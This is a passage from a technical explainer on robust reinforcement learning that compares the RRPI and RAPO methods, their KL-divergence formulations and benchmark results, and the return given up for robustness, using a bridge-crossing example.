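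Lin and colleagues address offline learning. Their method, robust regularized policy iteration (RRPI), first trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. The networks learn from the same data, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of it and disagree where there is little. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For each state and action, it computes a target with each network and keeps the lowest:

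$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p}\, E_p\Big[\alpha \log E_{a' \sim \mu}\exp\frac{Q(s',a')}{\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy.

2. It moves the policy towards $\mu(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$.
3. It updates the reference policy to follow the new one.

Lin and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never falls if each round is solved exactly, with the previous policy as the reference. As with repeated I-projections, the policy also becomes increasingly deterministic, so the entropy bonus doesn't cause crossings indefinitely.

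RRPI was tested on 18 datasets from three simulated robots in D4RL, a standard collection of offline data. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that also plans pessimistically over models, and 73.7 for Conservative Q-Learning. RRPI beat PMDB on 11 of the 18 datasets, but its higher average depends on two datasets from a walking robot, and PMDB averaged slightly higher on the other 16. RRPI's largest loss to PMDB was on expert data from the HalfCheetah robot, where it scored 90.7 and PMDB scored 105.7.

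To isolate the effect of the worst case, Lin and colleagues also trained with a randomly chosen network instead of the most pessimistic one. Scores fell by 1.2% to 71.9% on every dataset and varied more between runs. In the full method, value estimates dropped sharply where the networks disagreed, and the policy learned to avoid those places.

These tests use the same environments that produced the data, so they measure protection against gaps in the data, not against later changes in the environment. The method also assumes that wherever the data are misleading, at least one network predicts a bad enough outcome. If the data contain no falls, all the networks may confidently predict a safe crossing, since they learned from the same data.

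### A divergence limit around a simulator

Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), uses a KL set around a group of simulators with different physical parameters. It relies on the identity

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p,\hat p)\le\varepsilon} E_p[V] = \max_{\eta > 0}\Big\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log E_{\hat p}[\exp(-\eta V)] - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the certainty equivalent from exponential utility. The second subtracts the amount that the adversary's penalty adds to the first. The algorithm only has to find one number, $\eta$, for each state and action, instead of searching over all distributions.

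This also fixes the problem that a single risk parameter had with gorges of different depths. With the divergence limit of 0.78 from the earlier example, the adversary can raise the risk of a fall from 0.01 to 0.3, whatever the depth. The bridge therefore scores −6 if the penalty for a fall is 20 and −60 if it is 200. The best $\eta$ is ten times smaller for the deeper gorge. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.23, the bridge over that gorge scored about −180.

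Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent collects experience in the nominal simulator.
2. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws several possible next states from the group of simulators. A neural network guesses $\eta$, a quick search corrects the guess to respect the limit, and the formula above gives the training target.
3. PPO updates the policy with these targets.
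4. The algorithm scores each simulator by how well the current policy does in it, then gives more weight to the ones where it does badly. A second KL limit keeps the weights close to their original values.

Since the formula takes a maximum over $\eta$, a wrong guess can only make the exact score too low. For the shallower gorge, $\eta = 0.1$ would give −8.4 instead of −6. Sampling errors are more dangerous because they raise the estimate on average, as Kim and Sreenath acknowledge. If the slip probability is 0.01, a batch of 16 next states contains no fall 85% of the time, and the target is then the same as for a perfectly safe bridge.

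Kim and Sreenath trained simulated robots with masses, friction and other parameters at 0.8 to 1.2 times their normal values, then tested them at 0.5 to 1.5 times. RAPO roughly matched PPO within the training range and did better than every other method outside it. Removing either the adversary for individual transitions or the reweighting of simulators made the agent less robust.

The harder test was a simulated drone that had to guide a payload hanging from a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The test doubled both limits and the random disturbances. EPOpt trains on the sampled simulators where the policy performs worst, and RARL trains against a second agent that pushes the robot.

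| Method | Error in training conditions | Error in changed conditions | Crashes in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors cover only successful flights, which makes the methods that crashed often look better. The crash rates are also less certain than they look. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights, although exactly 20 flights could not produce crash rates of 12% or 16%. Even a method with a true crash rate of 14% would complete 20 flights without a crash about 5% of the time.

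RAPO assumes that the designer knows which physical parameters might vary and can simulate them. It can reweight only the simulators in its group, and its KL limit rules out any outcome that none of them produces. The payload test went beyond the training range, but only for parameters that had varied in training.

### The cost of caution

A robust policy gives up some return if the nominal model is correct. Without an entropy bonus, this loss is at most the gap between the nominally optimal policy's return under the nominal model and its worst-case return. This is because the robust policy has the best worst case, and its return under the nominal model is at least that high. For the bridge, with a nominal slip probability of 0.01 and a highest one of 0.2, the worst case is −4, which is 3.8 below the nominal return, so the loss is at most 3.8. The actual loss from taking the road is 2.8.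 Kim and Sreenath prove that for a KL set, the gap between a policy's nominal value and its worst case grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so quadrupling the KL limit $\varepsilon$ at most doubles the bound.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many next states the algorithm examines for each target. Mankowitz and colleagues used three simulators because larger sets gave similar results. Kim and Sreenath found that going from 4 to 16 simulators raised the normalized return from 0.50 to 0.62 on a four-legged robot and from 0.72 to 0.78 on Hopper, but 32 gave little or no further improvement. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO, but every run in this comparison finished within 45 minutes.

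Choosing the size of the set is harder. The agent prefers the bridge if the set stops at a slip probability of 0.14, but not if it extends to 0.16. Data can settle the question if the bridge is safe, but someone has to collect the data by crossing the bridge before knowing whether it is. After 19 crossings without a fall, a designer can rule out a slip probability of 0.15 or more with 95% confidence, and a robust agent would then prefer the bridge.
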